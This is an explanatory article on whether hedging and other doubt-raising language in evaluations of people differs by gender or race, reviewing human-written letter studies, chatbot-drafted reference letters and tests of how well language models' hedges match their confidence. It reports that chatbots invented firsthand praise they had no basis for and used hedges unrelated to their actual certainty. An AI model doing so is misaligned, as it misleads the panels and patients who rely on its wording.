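# Unequal certainty language in AI-drafted evaluations of people

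## How written evaluations express doubt, and which of them AI now drafts

Reference letters, performance reviews, clinical notes and the reasons lenders give for credit decisions all describe a person to someone who will make a decision about them. The wording also shows how sure the writer is. Words like "might" and "appears to" weaken a statement, while "clearly" strengthens it. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now write first drafts of many such documents, and the wording of a draft could be less certain for people from one group than for people from another, even when the facts are the same. Researchers first looked for this pattern in human writing and have more recently begun to test AI drafts for it.

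Take an analyst who led a billing migration, finished it two weeks early and trained four new colleagues. Her manager could write:

> She led the billing migration, finished it two weeks early and trained four new colleagues. She is ready to run a larger team.

Or the manager could write:

> She appears to have led the billing migration and, as far as I know, finished it two weeks early. I understand that she also trained four new colleagues. She may be ready to run a larger team.

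Her record is the same in both versions, but a promotion panel that reads the firm one will assume that the manager saw the work firsthand. A panel that reads the hedged one will probably conclude that the manager wasn't there, or has a reservation and would rather not state it.

Expressions of doubt can strongly affect whether readers rely on a statement. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed 25 people trivia questions about capital cities, with only the opening words of a chatbot's answer ("I think it's..."). Participants chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up later. About 90% chose to look it up after a hedged opening, while nearly 90% relied on the chatbot after either a confident opening or a plain statement. Confident wording therefore increased reliance very little compared with plain wording, while hedging greatly reduced it. The 90% figure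 will not carry over to personnel files, because a promotion panel weighs many sentences together and usually has nowhere to look up the answer, but hedging might still affect readers more than confident wording does.

A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a claim, and a booster is one that strengthens it. An evidential marks a statement as someone's report rather than as fact. Faint praise is so weak or irrelevant that the reader wonders what the writer left out. The table gives invented examples of all four.

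| | Reference letter | Performance review | Clinical note | Loan memo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | "She may do well in graduate study." | "He seems to meet his deadlines." | "Pain is possibly from a kidney stone." | "Income appears stable." |
| Booster | "She will certainly do well in graduate study." | "He clearly meets his deadlines." | "Pain is definitely from a kidney stone." | "Income is without doubt stable." |
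| Evidential | "Colleagues tell me she teaches well." | "By his own account, he led the project." | "Patient claims the pain is severe." | "Applicant states that income is stable." |
| Faint praise | "She attended every class." | "He is rarely late." | "Patient is making some effort with her tablets." | "Applicant has avoided bankruptcy." |

Research on reference letters calls hedging, faint praise, negativity and irrelevant information "doubt raisers". The simplest measure is the hedging rate, the number of hedges per 100 words. The second version of the analyst's review has three hedges ("appears to", "as far as I know", "may") in 37 words, a rate of about 8, and the first version has none. The hedging rate misses faint praise such as "He is rarely late", which contains no hedge but can still raise doubt about an employee.

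### Warranted and unequal doubt

Some doubt in an evaluation is warranted and useful to the reader. A manager who has supervised someone for only three weeks, for example, should write "she seems reliable". Doubt is unequal when the writer has the same evidence about two people but hedges more about one of them because of the group that person belongs to.

The wording of doubt is unfair only when it differs between people for whom the evidence is equally strong. Thin evidence may often have an unfair cause. For example, a manager might spend less time with some team members than with others. In that case the unfairness lies in the supervision, and deleting the hedges would not correct it. Deleting them would also mislead the promotion panel about the strength of the evidence.

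A raw gap in hedging between groups does not show whether the extra hedges are warranted. Suppose a manager uses 1 hedge per 100 words for people they know well and 3 for people they barely know, regardless of group. If the manager knows 80% of group A well but only 50% of group B, and barely knows the rest, the averages are 1.4 for group A and 2.0 for group B. All of the hedges are warranted, and the gap exists because the manager knows a smaller share of group B well.

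Comparing averages can also hide unequal treatment. Suppose the manager now knows 55% of group A well and 80% of group B, and adds half a hedge per 100 words for everyone in group B. Both groups then average 1.9 hedges per 100 words. An auditor who compared only the averages would find no difference, although the manager treats every member of group B worse than a member of group A whom the manager knows equally well.

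### The name-swap test and effect size

A name-swap test checks for unequal doubt by giving a model the same facts twice and changing only the name, the pronoun or the stated group. If the drafts about "Emily" hedge more than the drafts about "Greg", weaker evidence cannot explain the difference. Models often produce different text from the same prompt, so one pair of drafts proves very little. The experimenter therefore generates many drafts for each name and compares how much they hedge on average.

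The design has limits. A name can suggest age, class or religion as well as gender or ethnicity, so it may be unclear which of them the model responded to. A result also holds only for the facts and instructions in the prompt. To show who received more doubt, a study must measure hedges, or something close to them, and report which set of drafts has more, not just that the two sets differ.

Studies often report the size of a gap as an effect size, written *d*. It is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual documents vary:

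*d* = (average of group B − average of group A) / standard deviation

If drafts about group B average 1.5 hedges per 100 words, drafts about group A average 1.3, and individual drafts typically vary by 0.4, then the gap between the averages is 0.2 and *d* is 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5. By convention, a *d* of about 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. When the scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.5 means that about 69% of the drafts about group B contain more hedging than the average draft about group A. That share would be about 58% with a *d* of 0.2 and 50% with no gap.

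The labels describe how much the groups overlap, not practical harm. A small effect can matter when a hospital or bank produces thousands of documents. When an effect is measured from only a dozen drafts, it may be noise even if it is large.

### What a model's hedge is worth

When a careful human writer hedges, a reader can reasonably suspect weak evidence. For language models that inference is much shakier.

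Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, measured how well a model's wording matches its confidence. They asked a model a factual question, then sampled 20 more answers to it. If half of those contradict the original answer, the model's confidence in it is 0.5. A second model rated how decisive the original answer sounded, also from 0 to 1. The closer the two numbers, the more faithful the wording. The faithfulness score is averaged over all levels of confidence, and a model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence gets 0.5. With ordinary prompts, models including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra scored between 0.52 and 0.57, because they never hedged, even when their answers varied. Telling the models to hedge when uncertain raised the best score to 0.70, but they still hedged on some answers they gave consistently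 and sounded decisive on others that kept changing.

The problem has persisted in newer models. *MetaFaith* (2025) compared a wide range of models, tasks and prompts and found the same broad mismatch, although better prompts improved the scores by up to 61%. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) still described the problem as largely unresolved in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*. To address it, they train a model to report accurate confidence scores, then convert those scores into hedges in a separate step.

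Even if a model doesn't use hedges the way people do, a reader could learn to decode them if the model used them consistently. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested for this consistency in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, using 13 models and 11 sets of questions. For each hedge, they calculated the model's average confidence in the sentences that contained it, then checked whether that average predicted the model's confidence elsewhere. It did so fairly well within one set of questions, where GPT-5's typical error was 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, but across different sets that error rose to 0.26. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better, with its error rising from 0.08 to 0.12, but its ranking of hedges from weak to strong changed a good deal from one set to the next. So a reader who had worked out what "likely" means in a model's answers on one subject could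 not safely assume it means the same on another.

These experiments compared a model's wording with its confidence in its own answers. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) is closer to review drafting, where the user usually supplies the facts. The study gave nine models 100 made-up forecasts, each a list of probabilities, and asked for two phrases per forecast: one for how likely the event was ("very likely", "unlikely") and one for how certain the forecast was ("highly certain", "somewhat uncertain"). A score of 1 meant that stronger phrases always went with higher numbers and that the model used the full range of phrases. GPT-5.4, the strongest model in the test, scored 0.96 on likelihood but only 0.37 on certainty, where no model scored above 0.40. All nine defaulted to middling phrases such as "somewhat certain", whatever the numbers were.

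That low score depends partly on how certainty is measured. GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57 when the researchers used the spread of the forecast. They also concede that avoiding extreme phrases may sometimes be sensible. But stating the key numbers in the prompt did not help any model, so the models seem to have trouble turning a known quantity into words. For most models, the quality of the match also changed with the framing of the task, for example as a cancer forecast or a restaurant tip, though not in a consistent direction. Framing had little effect on GPT-5.4.

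None of these experiments asked a model to describe a person, so they cannot show that models hedge more about one group than another. A model that hedges badly but equally across groups has an accuracy problem, not a fairness problem. The experiments do undercut the natural defense of a hedged draft, which is that the model must have found weak evidence in the file.

### How widely AI drafts these documents

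The best adoption figures are for clinical notes. The American Medical Association surveyed 1,692 US physicians in January and February 2026 for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). Among those who answered the question on use, 30% used AI to create discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, up from 20% in 2024, and 28% used it for billing codes, medical charts or visit notes, up from 21%. Physicians could choose both, so the two shares can't be added together. The survey's headline figure of 81% includes physicians who were unsure which AI tools their practice offers, so it is too high for this purpose; 72% used AI for at least one task.

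Many clinical drafts come from ambient scribes, AI tools that record a visit and write the note from the conversation. In a survey by Doximity, a networking company for physicians, 29% of respondents used scribes or similar voice tools in January 2026, up from 20% in April 2025.

The firmest evidence on performance reviews comes from individual employers. Citi confirmed to HR Dive that its tool, Citi Performance Assist, gathers information about an employee from the bank's systems and drafts the manager's evaluation. Employees can opt out, and fewer than 1% had done so. The bank launched the tool in October 2025, the same month Bloomberg Law's *Citi Looks to AI to Help Bosses Write Performance Reviews* (2025) reported the plans. JPMorgan Chase lets managers write reviews with an internal chatbot but forbids them to use AI for performance scores, pay or promotion decisions, according to Carrier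 Management (2025). Managers must therefore score employees without AI, but the chatbot can still write the accompanying comments, where any hedging would appear.

Polls suggest that the practice reaches well beyond banks, but they are rough. In October 2026 TechRadar's *Your boss might be using AI to write your performance review* reported a survey by the company Headway in which 33% of 1,000 managers had used AI to write feedback or prepare a review. A similar survey a year earlier found 41%. It was probably the ZeroBounce poll of 1,000 US professionals that Tech Edition (2025) described. Different companies ran the two polls, so the drop is weak evidence of a trend.

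Surveys of organizations give lower numbers. SHRM, the US association for human resources staff, surveyed 1,908 HR professionals in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*, and 39% said their organization used AI somewhere in HR. The consultancy WTW found that 37% of organizations use AI in performance management, Benefits Canada reported. WTW also gives figures of 37% for performance reviews and 44% for goal setting. Because the goal-setting figure is higher than the overall one, these two must be shares of a smaller group, most likely the organizations that already use AI in performance management. If so, about 14% of all organizations (37% of 37%) use it for reviews. This is compatible with a third of managers using AI for reviews, since many managers use chatbots without waiting for a company policy.

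None of these figures covers reference letters or credit narratives, the written accounts of a loan applicant's creditworthiness that lenders keep in internal memos or send to the applicant. The closest figure, SHRM's 27% for AI in recruiting, is a poor substitute because recruiters commonly use AI for tasks like reading résumés and scheduling interviews. The rates for clinical notes don't help either, because hospitals buy AI scribes and roll them out to whole departments, while a professor can paste a student's résumé into a chatbot without anyone else knowing.

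## Doubt raisers in reference letters written by people

An AI-drafted reference letter that hedges slightly more about women could still be fairer than the letter a professor would have written alone, so judging it requires knowing how people write these letters. In the most careful count, from one psychology department, letters about women contained slightly more doubt than letters about men. Much larger studies in other fields mostly report no disadvantage for women, but most measured something other than doubt.

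### Medical faculty in the 1990s

A member of the hiring committee at a large American medical school wanted to know whether letters for women differed from letters for men. Trix and Psenka (2003) investigated this in *Exploring the color of glass* by reading all 312 letters for the people the school hired between 1992 and 1995. Eighty-nine letters recommended women, 222 recommended men and one recommended a couple. Men wrote 85% of the letters.

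The letters were short, about 250 words on average, and mostly very positive, so a lukewarm remark stood out. Trix and Psenka called such remarks doubt raisers and counted six kinds: negative language, hedges, faint praise, irrelevant information, potentially negative comments ("he responds well to feedback") and unexplained comments. One letter for a urologist contains several. The writer mentions that she is "quite close to my wife", says without explanation that she has chosen to leave the laboratory, and adds that she "tries hard to communicate" with patients.

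At least one doubt raiser appeared in 24% of the letters for women and 12% of the letters for men. Letters with doubt raisers contained an average of 1.7 for women and 1.3 for men, which works out to about 0.41 per letter for women and 0.16 for men across all letters. Letters for women were also more likely to leave out something basic, such as any evaluation of the applicant's work (15% against 6%). A count of hedges would miss these omissions, although they probably leave a reader with as much doubt as a hedge does.

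The main weakness of Trix and Psenka's study is the coding. They coded the letters themselves, knew each applicant's gender and were looking for differences. Whether a phrase raises doubt is often a matter of interpretation. They classed "tries hard to communicate" as a hedge, but another reader could take it as a compliment, and a coder who expects letters about women to express doubt is more likely to find it.

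They also made no adjustment for publications or experience, and for legal reasons they saw letters only for successful applicants, which could bias the result in either direction. If the school held women to a higher standard, it would have turned away women whose letters raised doubts, and the gap among all applicants would be wider than 24% to 12%. If it favored women, some would have got in despite weaker letters, and the gap would be narrower.

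The statistics are less of a problem than critics have suggested. Trix and Psenka report a p-value of 0.01, meaning chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 1 time in 100. Their calculation treats every letter as independent, but each applicant had about three letters, and letters about the same person tend to agree. If they agreed about as much as letters in a later psychology sample, the p-value would rise only to about 0.03.

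### Applicants to a psychology department

Madera, Hebl and colleagues (2018), in *Raising Doubt in Letters of Recommendation for Academia*, avoided most of these weaknesses. They analyzed 624 letters for 174 applicants (85 women and 89 men) for eight assistant professor jobs in one psychology department at a research university in the southern United States. They first deleted names, institutions and anything else that revealed the applicant's or writer's gender. Three trained coders, who did not know the purpose of the study, then counted the doubt raisers in each letter and rated how much doubt of each type it contained. The coders agreed closely with one another.

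Madera and colleagues reduced the six kinds of doubt raiser to four. The table shows how many letters contained at least one of each.

| Type | Example | Letters for women | Letters for men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint praise | "needs only minimum supervision" | 30% | 24% |
| Hedging | "might not be the best" | 20% | 15% |
| Negativity | "does not have much teaching experience" | 14% | 10% |
| Irrelevant information | "is active in church" | 12% | 16% |

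Letters for women contained an average of 0.69 doubt raisers and letters for men 0.55, so women's letters had about one more doubt raiser for every seven letters. The published averages and standard deviations give an effect size (*d*) of about 0.17 for these counts and about 0.28 for a score that combines the counts with the coders' ratings. Both effects are small.

The difference came mostly from the minority of letters with two or more doubt raisers. Nearly the same share of letters for women and men had at least one (54% and 51%), but 13% of the letters for women had two or more, compared with 7% of those for men.

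Weaker records might have explained the gap, so the analysis controlled for ten things: total publications, first-author publications, the impact factor of the applicant's best journal, honors, courses taught, postdoctoral years, years in graduate school, the ranking of the applicant's school, the position and the length of the letter. Some adjustment was necessary because the men averaged 1.4 years in postdoctoral posts and the women 0.7. The difference remained statistically significant after applying all ten controls and accounting for multiple letters about the same person. It was also significant for negativity, hedging and faint praise separately, but not for irrelevant information.

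However, the study did not measure how well each writer knew the applicant, and a CV does not show this. If professors in the sample had worked less closely with women, some of the extra hedges would accurately reflect limited evidence. Other doubt raisers repeated facts from the CV, such as one writer's remark that a woman had "not published a huge amount". The controls account for this kind of remark fairly well, since two-thirds of all the doubt raisers concerned research productivity. They are much less useful for a hedge like "I assume she will be a relatively good teacher", which could reflect either a stereotype or the fact that the professor never saw her teach.

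Men wrote 430 of the letters and women wrote 179. The writer's gender had no significant effect on the number of doubt raisers or on the gap between male and female applicants. If the gap reflects a stereotype, women probably share it. Having more women write letters would probably not remove the gap.

Only 14% of the variation in doubt raisers was between applicants, and the rest was between letters about the same person. Trix and Psenka describe an older experiment with surgical residency letters that had a similar result. Surgeons ranked two letters among the worst, although the other letters for the same students were among the best. A search committee that reads one hedged letter may therefore learn more about the writer's habits than about the candidate.

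### How one sentence changes a reader's judgment

To test whether doubt raisers affect readers, Madera and colleagues asked 305 professors to read a one-page letter about an applicant called AA and rate AA's competence on a scale from 1 to 7. Only AA's gender and one sentence about AA's future in research varied between letters. In the control version, the writer believed that AA "will be a solid independent researcher". In the hedged version, the writer was "uncertain that AA has the potential" to become one of the best researchers, but said AA could be a solid one. In the negative version, the writer said AA "does not have the skills to be the best researcher" the reader had ever seen, but could still succeed.

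| Version of the sentence | Research competence, all readers | When AA was a man | When AA was a woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 3.78 | 3.81 | 3.76 |
| Irrelevant information | 3.96 | 3.78 | 4.12 |
| Faint praise | 3.52 | 3.66 | 3.34 |
| Hedging | 3.43 | 3.15 | 3.67 |
| Negativity | 2.89 | 2.56 | 3.21 |

The study's press release listed three harmful types of doubt raiser, but the paper's follow-up tests support only two, negativity and hedging. The evidence for negativity is strong, with the negative sentence lowering the rating by 0.89 points (*d* ≈ 0.7).

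The evidence that hedging does harm is much weaker than the paper suggests, though hedging may well do harm. The hedged sentence lowered the rating by 0.35 points, a *d* of about 0.3, and only around 50 professors read each version. A simple comparison of the hedged and control versions, using the published averages, spreads and group sizes, gives a p-value of about 0.12, which is not significant. It is also hard to see how the tests could separate hedging from faint praise, since their ratings differ by only 0.09. The group sizes in the table add up to 281 readers instead of 305, so the published figures may contain an error.

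Madera and colleagues conclude that doubt raisers hurt men and women equally, because a test for a difference between the two penalties was not significant, but the average penalties look far from equal. Hedging lowered the man's rating by 0.66 points and the woman's by only 0.09, and negativity lowered his by 1.25 and hers by 0.55. Faint praise hurt the woman more, lowering her rating by 0.42 points and the man's by 0.15. With fewer than 30 readers on average for each combination of sentence and gender, the experiment could have missed a real difference, and the apparent differences could equally be noise. This uncertainty matters because the argument that hedging disadvantages women assumes both that letters contain more hedges about women and that readers mark people down for hedges. If readers barely react to a hedge about a woman, the extra hedges do her little harm.

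Ratings of AA's teaching did not differ significantly between versions, probably because every version of the sentence was about research. The hedge in the experiment, "I am uncertain" at the start of a paragraph, is also hard to overlook. A "may" or "appears to" in the middle of a paragraph probably has a smaller effect.

### Evidence from other fields

Other studies have found the same pattern, though few used the same measure. *Gender and culture bias in letters of recommendation*, a study of applicants to master's programs in computing, describes an analysis of letters for 332 doctors applying for surgical residencies. Writers used doubt raisers more often about the women. Madera and colleagues cite Isaac and colleagues (2011), who found that tentative phrases such as "she might" were more common in evaluations of female medical students. Evidence from geoscience concerns overall tone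 instead of hedging. Women applying for postdoctoral fellowships were half as likely as men to receive an excellent letter rather than a good one.

*Why so Few, Still?* describes an experiment that avoids the problem of unequal records by using a single CV. The 238 psychologists who reviewed it made four times as many doubt-raising comments when it carried a woman's name as when it carried a man's. They were commenting on a CV, however, rather than writing reference letters.

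That experiment, from 1999, is the oldest and smallest of seven listed in *Organized Dogmatism Controls the Message about Gender Bias in the Academy* (Ceci and Williams, 2026), in which faculty rated matched CVs or descriptions of applicants for academic jobs. In the other six, faculty preferred the woman. These experiments measured ratings and hiring preferences, so they don't show whether the same faculty would hedge more when writing about a woman. But they do make it less likely that academics today generally think less of women than of men with the same record.

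The broadest review of letters also supports the skeptics. In *Exploring gender bias in six key domains of academic science*, Kahn, Ceci and Williams (2023) conclude that women on the tenure track are at parity with men in recommendation letters. The three disagreed on the subject and spent nearly five years analyzing the evidence together, a method called adversarial collaboration. For letters, they compared nine studies covering 1990 to 2017, according to a summary by the Association for Psychological Science, which published the review. They found no evidence that letters written for women after 2000 were shorter than men's, raised more doubts or used different words.

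This does not necessarily contradict the older results, because letter writers may have changed. All of Trix and Psenka's letters date from before 2000. Madera and colleagues first published on their psychology letters in 2009, so some of those may be nearly as old. The same review did find bias against women in teaching ratings and salaries, which makes it harder to dismiss as the work of reviewers who were set on finding no bias.

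*Assessing Gender Bias in Particle Physics and Social Science Recommendations* (Bernstein, Macy and colleagues, 2022) is the largest single study behind the skeptical view. The researchers collected 2,206 letters written between 2011 and 2017 for assistant professor positions in experimental particle physics, where women are scarce, and in psychology and sociology, where they are not. They counted words from eight standard lists, such as words for achievement, ability and negative emotion. Few differences between letters for women and letters for men were significant, and most of those favored women. Male physicists used fewer negative words about women than about men, but the difference was less than one word in a 1,000-word letter. Physicists also called women "brilliant" in nearly three times as many letters as they did men.

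Some results were unfavorable to women. Male physicists more often described women with words like "hardworking", which some researchers regard as faint praise. In a separate search for any word that distinguished the letters, the results favored women in social science but men in physics.

Bernstein and colleagues deliberately left doubt raisers out of their measures. Particle physicists often work in very large teams and routinely state the limits of what they know about a candidate, with remarks like "I cannot assess their analysis skills". Some attach a standard paragraph explaining that they write too many letters to know every candidate well. In that field such remarks show that the writer is being precise, and colleagues would not normally read them as criticism. This is a strong objection to simply counting doubt raisers. A paragraph that a writer attaches to every letter adds the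 same number of hedges for men and women and gives the reader no information about either.

Bernstein and colleagues read every letter by hand and looked for openly doubtful remarks, such as one placing a candidate in the "average range" for talent. They found fewer than six, all about men. Madera and colleagues' coders, by contrast, found a doubt raiser in 52% of their letters. At that rate, Bernstein and colleagues' larger sample would contain more than 1,100 doubtful letters. Psychologists and physicists might write differently, but a difference that large must come mostly from the definition. Bernstein and colleagues were looking for remarks much blunter than "might make a good colleague". Their result is good evidence that damning remarks about women are rare in recent letters, but weak evidence about mild hedging.

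Another of their checks has a similar limit. To rule out differences in merit, they compared how male and female writers described the same people, using 918 letters for 234 candidates who had letters from both. They found no greater differences than in the full sample. This comparison would reveal a bias that only male writers had, but not one that male and female writers shared, which is the pattern Madera and colleagues reported.

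The skeptical evidence also comes from a smaller group of researchers than it first appears. Ceci and Williams cite Bernstein and colleagues as an example of the meta-analyses that found no bias in letters, but that work is a single study, which Ceci and Williams co-wrote.

Medical training offers more independent evidence. *How Prominent Are Gender Bias, Racial Bias, and Score Inflation* (Burkhart, Lavu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed eight studies of letters for orthopaedic surgery residencies, covering 18,987 letters for 6,179 applicants. It found no evidence of bias against women, and most of the studies that compared word choice found stronger wording for women. *Evaluating Changes in the Language Used in Letters of Recommendations* (Dai, Appiah-Ofori and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,523 letters for applicants whom one orthopaedic program interviewed between 2014 and 2022. Male writers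 used more words about achievement and power when they described women, and more words about research when they described men. Orthopaedics has fewer women than any other specialty, so if a stereotype affects letters in male-dominated fields, it should have been visible there.

These results count against a general tendency to praise women less, but they are weaker evidence about doubt. Software that counts achievement words would give "she may become an outstanding surgeon" much the same score as "she will become an outstanding surgeon". Many of the orthopaedic letters were also standardized forms, on which the writer mainly ticks ratings. In two of the studies, writers placed 36% and 42% of applicants in the top 10%, and ratings this inflated could hide a gap between men and women. When so many applicants get a top rating, a writer with reservations has to express them some other way, such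 as by hedging in the comments.

Older letters in medicine and psychology contained more doubt raisers when the applicant was a woman, and the gap in psychology remained under blind coding and after controlling for the applicants' records. This evidence doesn't establish that letters written today show the same gap in every field. A blind count of hedges in recent letters, with a record of how well each writer knew the applicant, would settle much of the dispute.

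### Race and ethnicity

Far less is known about how doubt raisers vary by race. Madera and colleagues did not record the race of applicants or writers, and most research on race and letters compares "agentic" words (such as those describing someone as confident or a leader) with "communal" words (such as those describing someone as warm or helpful). *Letters of Recommendation by High School Counselors in Selective College Admissions* reports that, in a study of 2,624 letters for 736 radiology residency applicants, male and senior faculty used more agentic terms for White and Asian applicants than for Black and Latino ones. A study of 339 general surgery residents found that writers tended to describe Black and Hispanic applicants in communal rather than agentic terms.

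Other samples show little or no difference. An analysis of 2,094 letters for pediatric residencies, summarized in *Modern artificial intelligence and large language models in graduate medical education* (Verghese, Iyer and colleagues, 2025), found no significant difference in agentic or communal language by the applicant's race or gender. Burkhart and colleagues found no consistent racial disparity in the orthopaedic letters either. *Race and gender based differences in descriptions of applicants*, a study of one orthopaedic program, found small differences in traditional letters but not in standardized ones.

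The radiology and surgery results give reason to suspect that writers describe Black and Hispanic applicants differently, but they do not show that writers express more uncertainty about them. Warmth and certainty are separate qualities of a description. A writer can call an applicant kind and generous without hedging, or add "as far as I know" when calling someone a confident leader.

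## Reference letters drafted by chatbots

No published test appears to have found that chatbots hedge more about women than about men in reference letters, but very few tests have measured hedging. Most tests compared how often the letters describe people as leaders or as warm, which reveals little about how sure a letter sounds. Two tests counted tentative words such as "may" and "might". Some prompts in the older test produced fewer of these words for women than for men, while the counts in the newer test did not differ significantly.

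### Tests of 2023 models

In *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT and Alpaca, a small open model. They took biographies from Wikipedia, made a male and a female version of each by swapping names and gendered words, and asked the models to write a reference letter from each version. ChatGPT produced 6,028 usable letters and Alpaca produced 4,228. Software then labeled each sentence as formal or informal, positive or negative, and agentic or communal.

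Both models wrote a larger share of agentic sentences about men. ChatGPT's letters for men were also more positive, and Alpaca's were more formal. The p-values are tiny, mainly because there were thousands of letters. If half the letters were about each gender, the published test statistics imply small effect sizes (*d*) for agentic language, about 0.27 in ChatGPT's letters and 0.26 in Alpaca's. *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?* (Wan and Chang, 2024) later found that the software used to label sentences as agentic or communal was right only 66% of the time. Random errors usually shrink a gap rather than create one, so the real difference may have been larger.

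None of the three labels measures doubt. For example, "I believe she could become a leading performer" is formal, positive and probably agentic, even though it hedges twice. One pair of passages in the paper hints at a difference in certainty. The letter for a man with experience in the food industry includes the booster "I have no doubt", while the matching letter for a woman praises her kindness. But Wan and colleagues picked that pair by hand to illustrate agentic language, and they did not count boosters.

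Wan and colleagues also examined content the models invented. A biography rarely records what someone is like to work with, so a model writing a letter from one has to make up much of what a referee would normally say. The researchers used another model to flag every sentence that did not follow from the biography, then compared the flagged sentences with the full letters. They concluded that the models' inventions spread and even amplified gender bias.

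Their tests don't support that conclusion well. They tested only whether the invented sentences scored higher than the full letters for men and lower for women. Several p-values are 1.00, which in a one-sided test means the difference clearly ran the other way. ChatGPT's invented sentences were therefore more formal, more positive and less agentic than its full letters for both genders. Alpaca's invented sentences also shifted in the same direction for men and women on all three measures. The shift might still have been larger for one gender, but they didn't test for that.

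The models invented firsthand impressions, which matters more for the question of doubt. One of ChatGPT's letters called a woman "a true joy to be around", although the model had only her biography. An honest writer in that position would have hedged or declined to write, so these letters expressed too little doubt about everyone.

Kaplan, Palitsky and colleagues (2024) included rough measures of doubt in *What's in a Name?*. They collected 1,400 letters from ChatGPT-3.5. Most came from six short prompts, such as "Write a letter of recommendation for [name] for a research position", each used with 100 historically male and 100 historically female names. The researchers analyzed the letters with LIWC, a program that calculates the percentage of a text's words that belong to lists such as "achievement" or "tentative". Before collecting the letters, they chose tentative words, negations ("not",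 "cannot") and words about risk as signs of doubt.

Kaplan and colleagues expected letters for women to contain more tentative words and more negations, the two word lists closest to hedging. The differences they describe ran the other way, with significantly fewer tentative words on two of the six prompts and fewer negations on three. Their abstract does report more "communal or doubt-raising language" for women on four prompts, but that phrase refers to a list of communal words and a list of words that guides to fair letter writing advise against, such as "hardworking" and "helpful". Some readers may hear "hardworking" as faint praise, but it isn't a hedge.

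Letters for women also scored higher on five of the six prompts for "clout", a LIWC score meant to capture how confident and authoritative a text sounds. Kaplan and colleagues interpret this as a paternalistic tone toward women. A simpler explanation may be that the letters for women contained more social words, which raise the score. Either way, the result doesn't support the idea that ChatGPT sounded less sure about women.

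The prompts contained only a name and the purpose of the letter, so they gave the model nothing to express uncertainty about. Nearly all the letters were so positive that overall tone barely varied, and Kaplan and colleagues dropped their measure of it. A test like this can show how a model describes a woman or a man by default, but not how it handles weak or mixed evidence about a person.

Prompts with few details may also exaggerate stereotypes. Wan and Chang report that chatbots show more gender bias than human writers, but they had no human-written reference letters to compare. Instead, they used ChatGPT letters that Wan and colleagues had generated from biographies. Their comparison therefore shows that chatbot letters had a smaller gender gap in agentic language when written from a full biography than from a few details such as a name and an occupation. The two sets came from different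 experiments, so this is only suggestive, but a model would plausibly rely more on stereotypes when it has few facts.

Kaplan and colleagues also found that tests using a single pair of names can mislead, because the difference between two names can be the reverse of the difference between the groups they represent. On the prompt for an early career award, letters for the 100 female names contained less agentic language on average than letters for the 100 male names. But when the researchers used the same prompt to generate 100 letters each for "Mary" and "James", Mary's contained more.

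Two smaller studies from the same period disagree even about gendered words, and neither measured expressions of doubt. *Gender Bias in Artificial Intelligence-Written Letters of Reference* (2024) used ChatGPT letters for otherwise identical men and women applying for residencies in ear, nose and throat surgery. The share of male-associated words was about the same for women (39%) and men (38%), while changing the applicant's school, research or activities made a significant difference. Desai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Perpetuates Bias*, found more references to compassion and empathy in letters for female surgeons and more to skill and reputation in letters for male surgeons, but they compared only three letters of each kind, far too few to separate a pattern from chance.

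### Hannah, Eric and Alex

The most useful evidence comes from a newer model, ChatGPT-5.0. For *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation*, Mao, Glenn and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 prompts, each describing a different relationship between a letter writer and a student applying for an orthopaedic surgery residency. In October 2025 they entered each prompt twice, once about "Hannah" with female pronouns and once about "Eric" with male pronouns. They switched off the chatbot's memory and deleted each chat before starting the next, so one letter could not influence another. About two weeks later they repeated the test with the name "Alex" in every prompt, changing only the pronouns.

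They then analyzed the letters with LIWC. The table shows the average percentage of words in the four categories most relevant to doubt.

| Category | Eric | Hannah | *p* | Alex (he) | Alex (she) | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tentative words | 0.925 | 0.870 | 0.663 | 1.079 | 1.160 | 0.580 |
| Negations | 0.409 | 0.497 | 0.357 | 0.350 | 0.460 | 0.205 |
| Negative tone | 0.085 | 0.103 | 0.571 | 0.146 | 0.104 | 0.175 |
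| Auxiliary verbs | 4.167 | 4.672 | 0.045 | 4.346 | 4.320 | 0.899 |

The letters for Eric averaged 305 words, 2.8 of them tentative, and those for Hannah averaged 310 words, 2.7 of them tentative. In the Alex letters, the averages were 3.3 tentative words for men and 3.7 for women. The slight difference changed direction between the two runs, which is what chance would produce if ChatGPT hedged equally about men and women.

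The test was too small to rule out a modest difference. The published p-values imply a 95% confidence interval from about one fewer tentative word per letter for Hannah to 0.6 more. For the Alex letters, the interval runs from 0.7 fewer for women to 1.2 more. ChatGPT was not hedging heavily about women, but a gap like the one in Madera and colleagues' psychology letters, about one extra doubt raiser for every seven letters, falls well within both ranges. Mao and colleagues calculated that their sample could reliably detect only effects of about 0.53 or larger, which is well above the gap in the psychology letters.

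Mao and colleagues argue that differences too small for their test to detect are less likely to influence readers. That is reasonable for a single letter, but less so for a chatbot that thousands of professors use.

### Auxiliary verbs and chance findings

Hannah's letters contained nearly two more auxiliary verbs per letter than Eric's. Mao and colleagues suggest that this could reflect hedging, because doubt raisers often contain such verbs, as in "she might do well".

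This argument is weak because the auxiliary verb category also includes "is", "has", "did" and "do", which don't express doubt. "She has published two papers" is as certain as "he published two papers", though only the first contains an auxiliary verb. If hedges like "may" and "might" had caused the increase, the count of tentative words should also have been higher for Hannah, but it was slightly lower. The difference in auxiliary verbs also disappeared in the Alex letters.

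Chance is a better explanation. Mao and colleagues compared 30 measures, excluding two categories that simply checked for words like "her" and "his", and counted any p-value below 0.05 as significant. If there were no real differences, we would expect one or two of the 30 to be significant by luck. Three were (auxiliary verbs, words about communication and personal pronouns). If the measures were independent, three or more would be significant by luck about one time in five.

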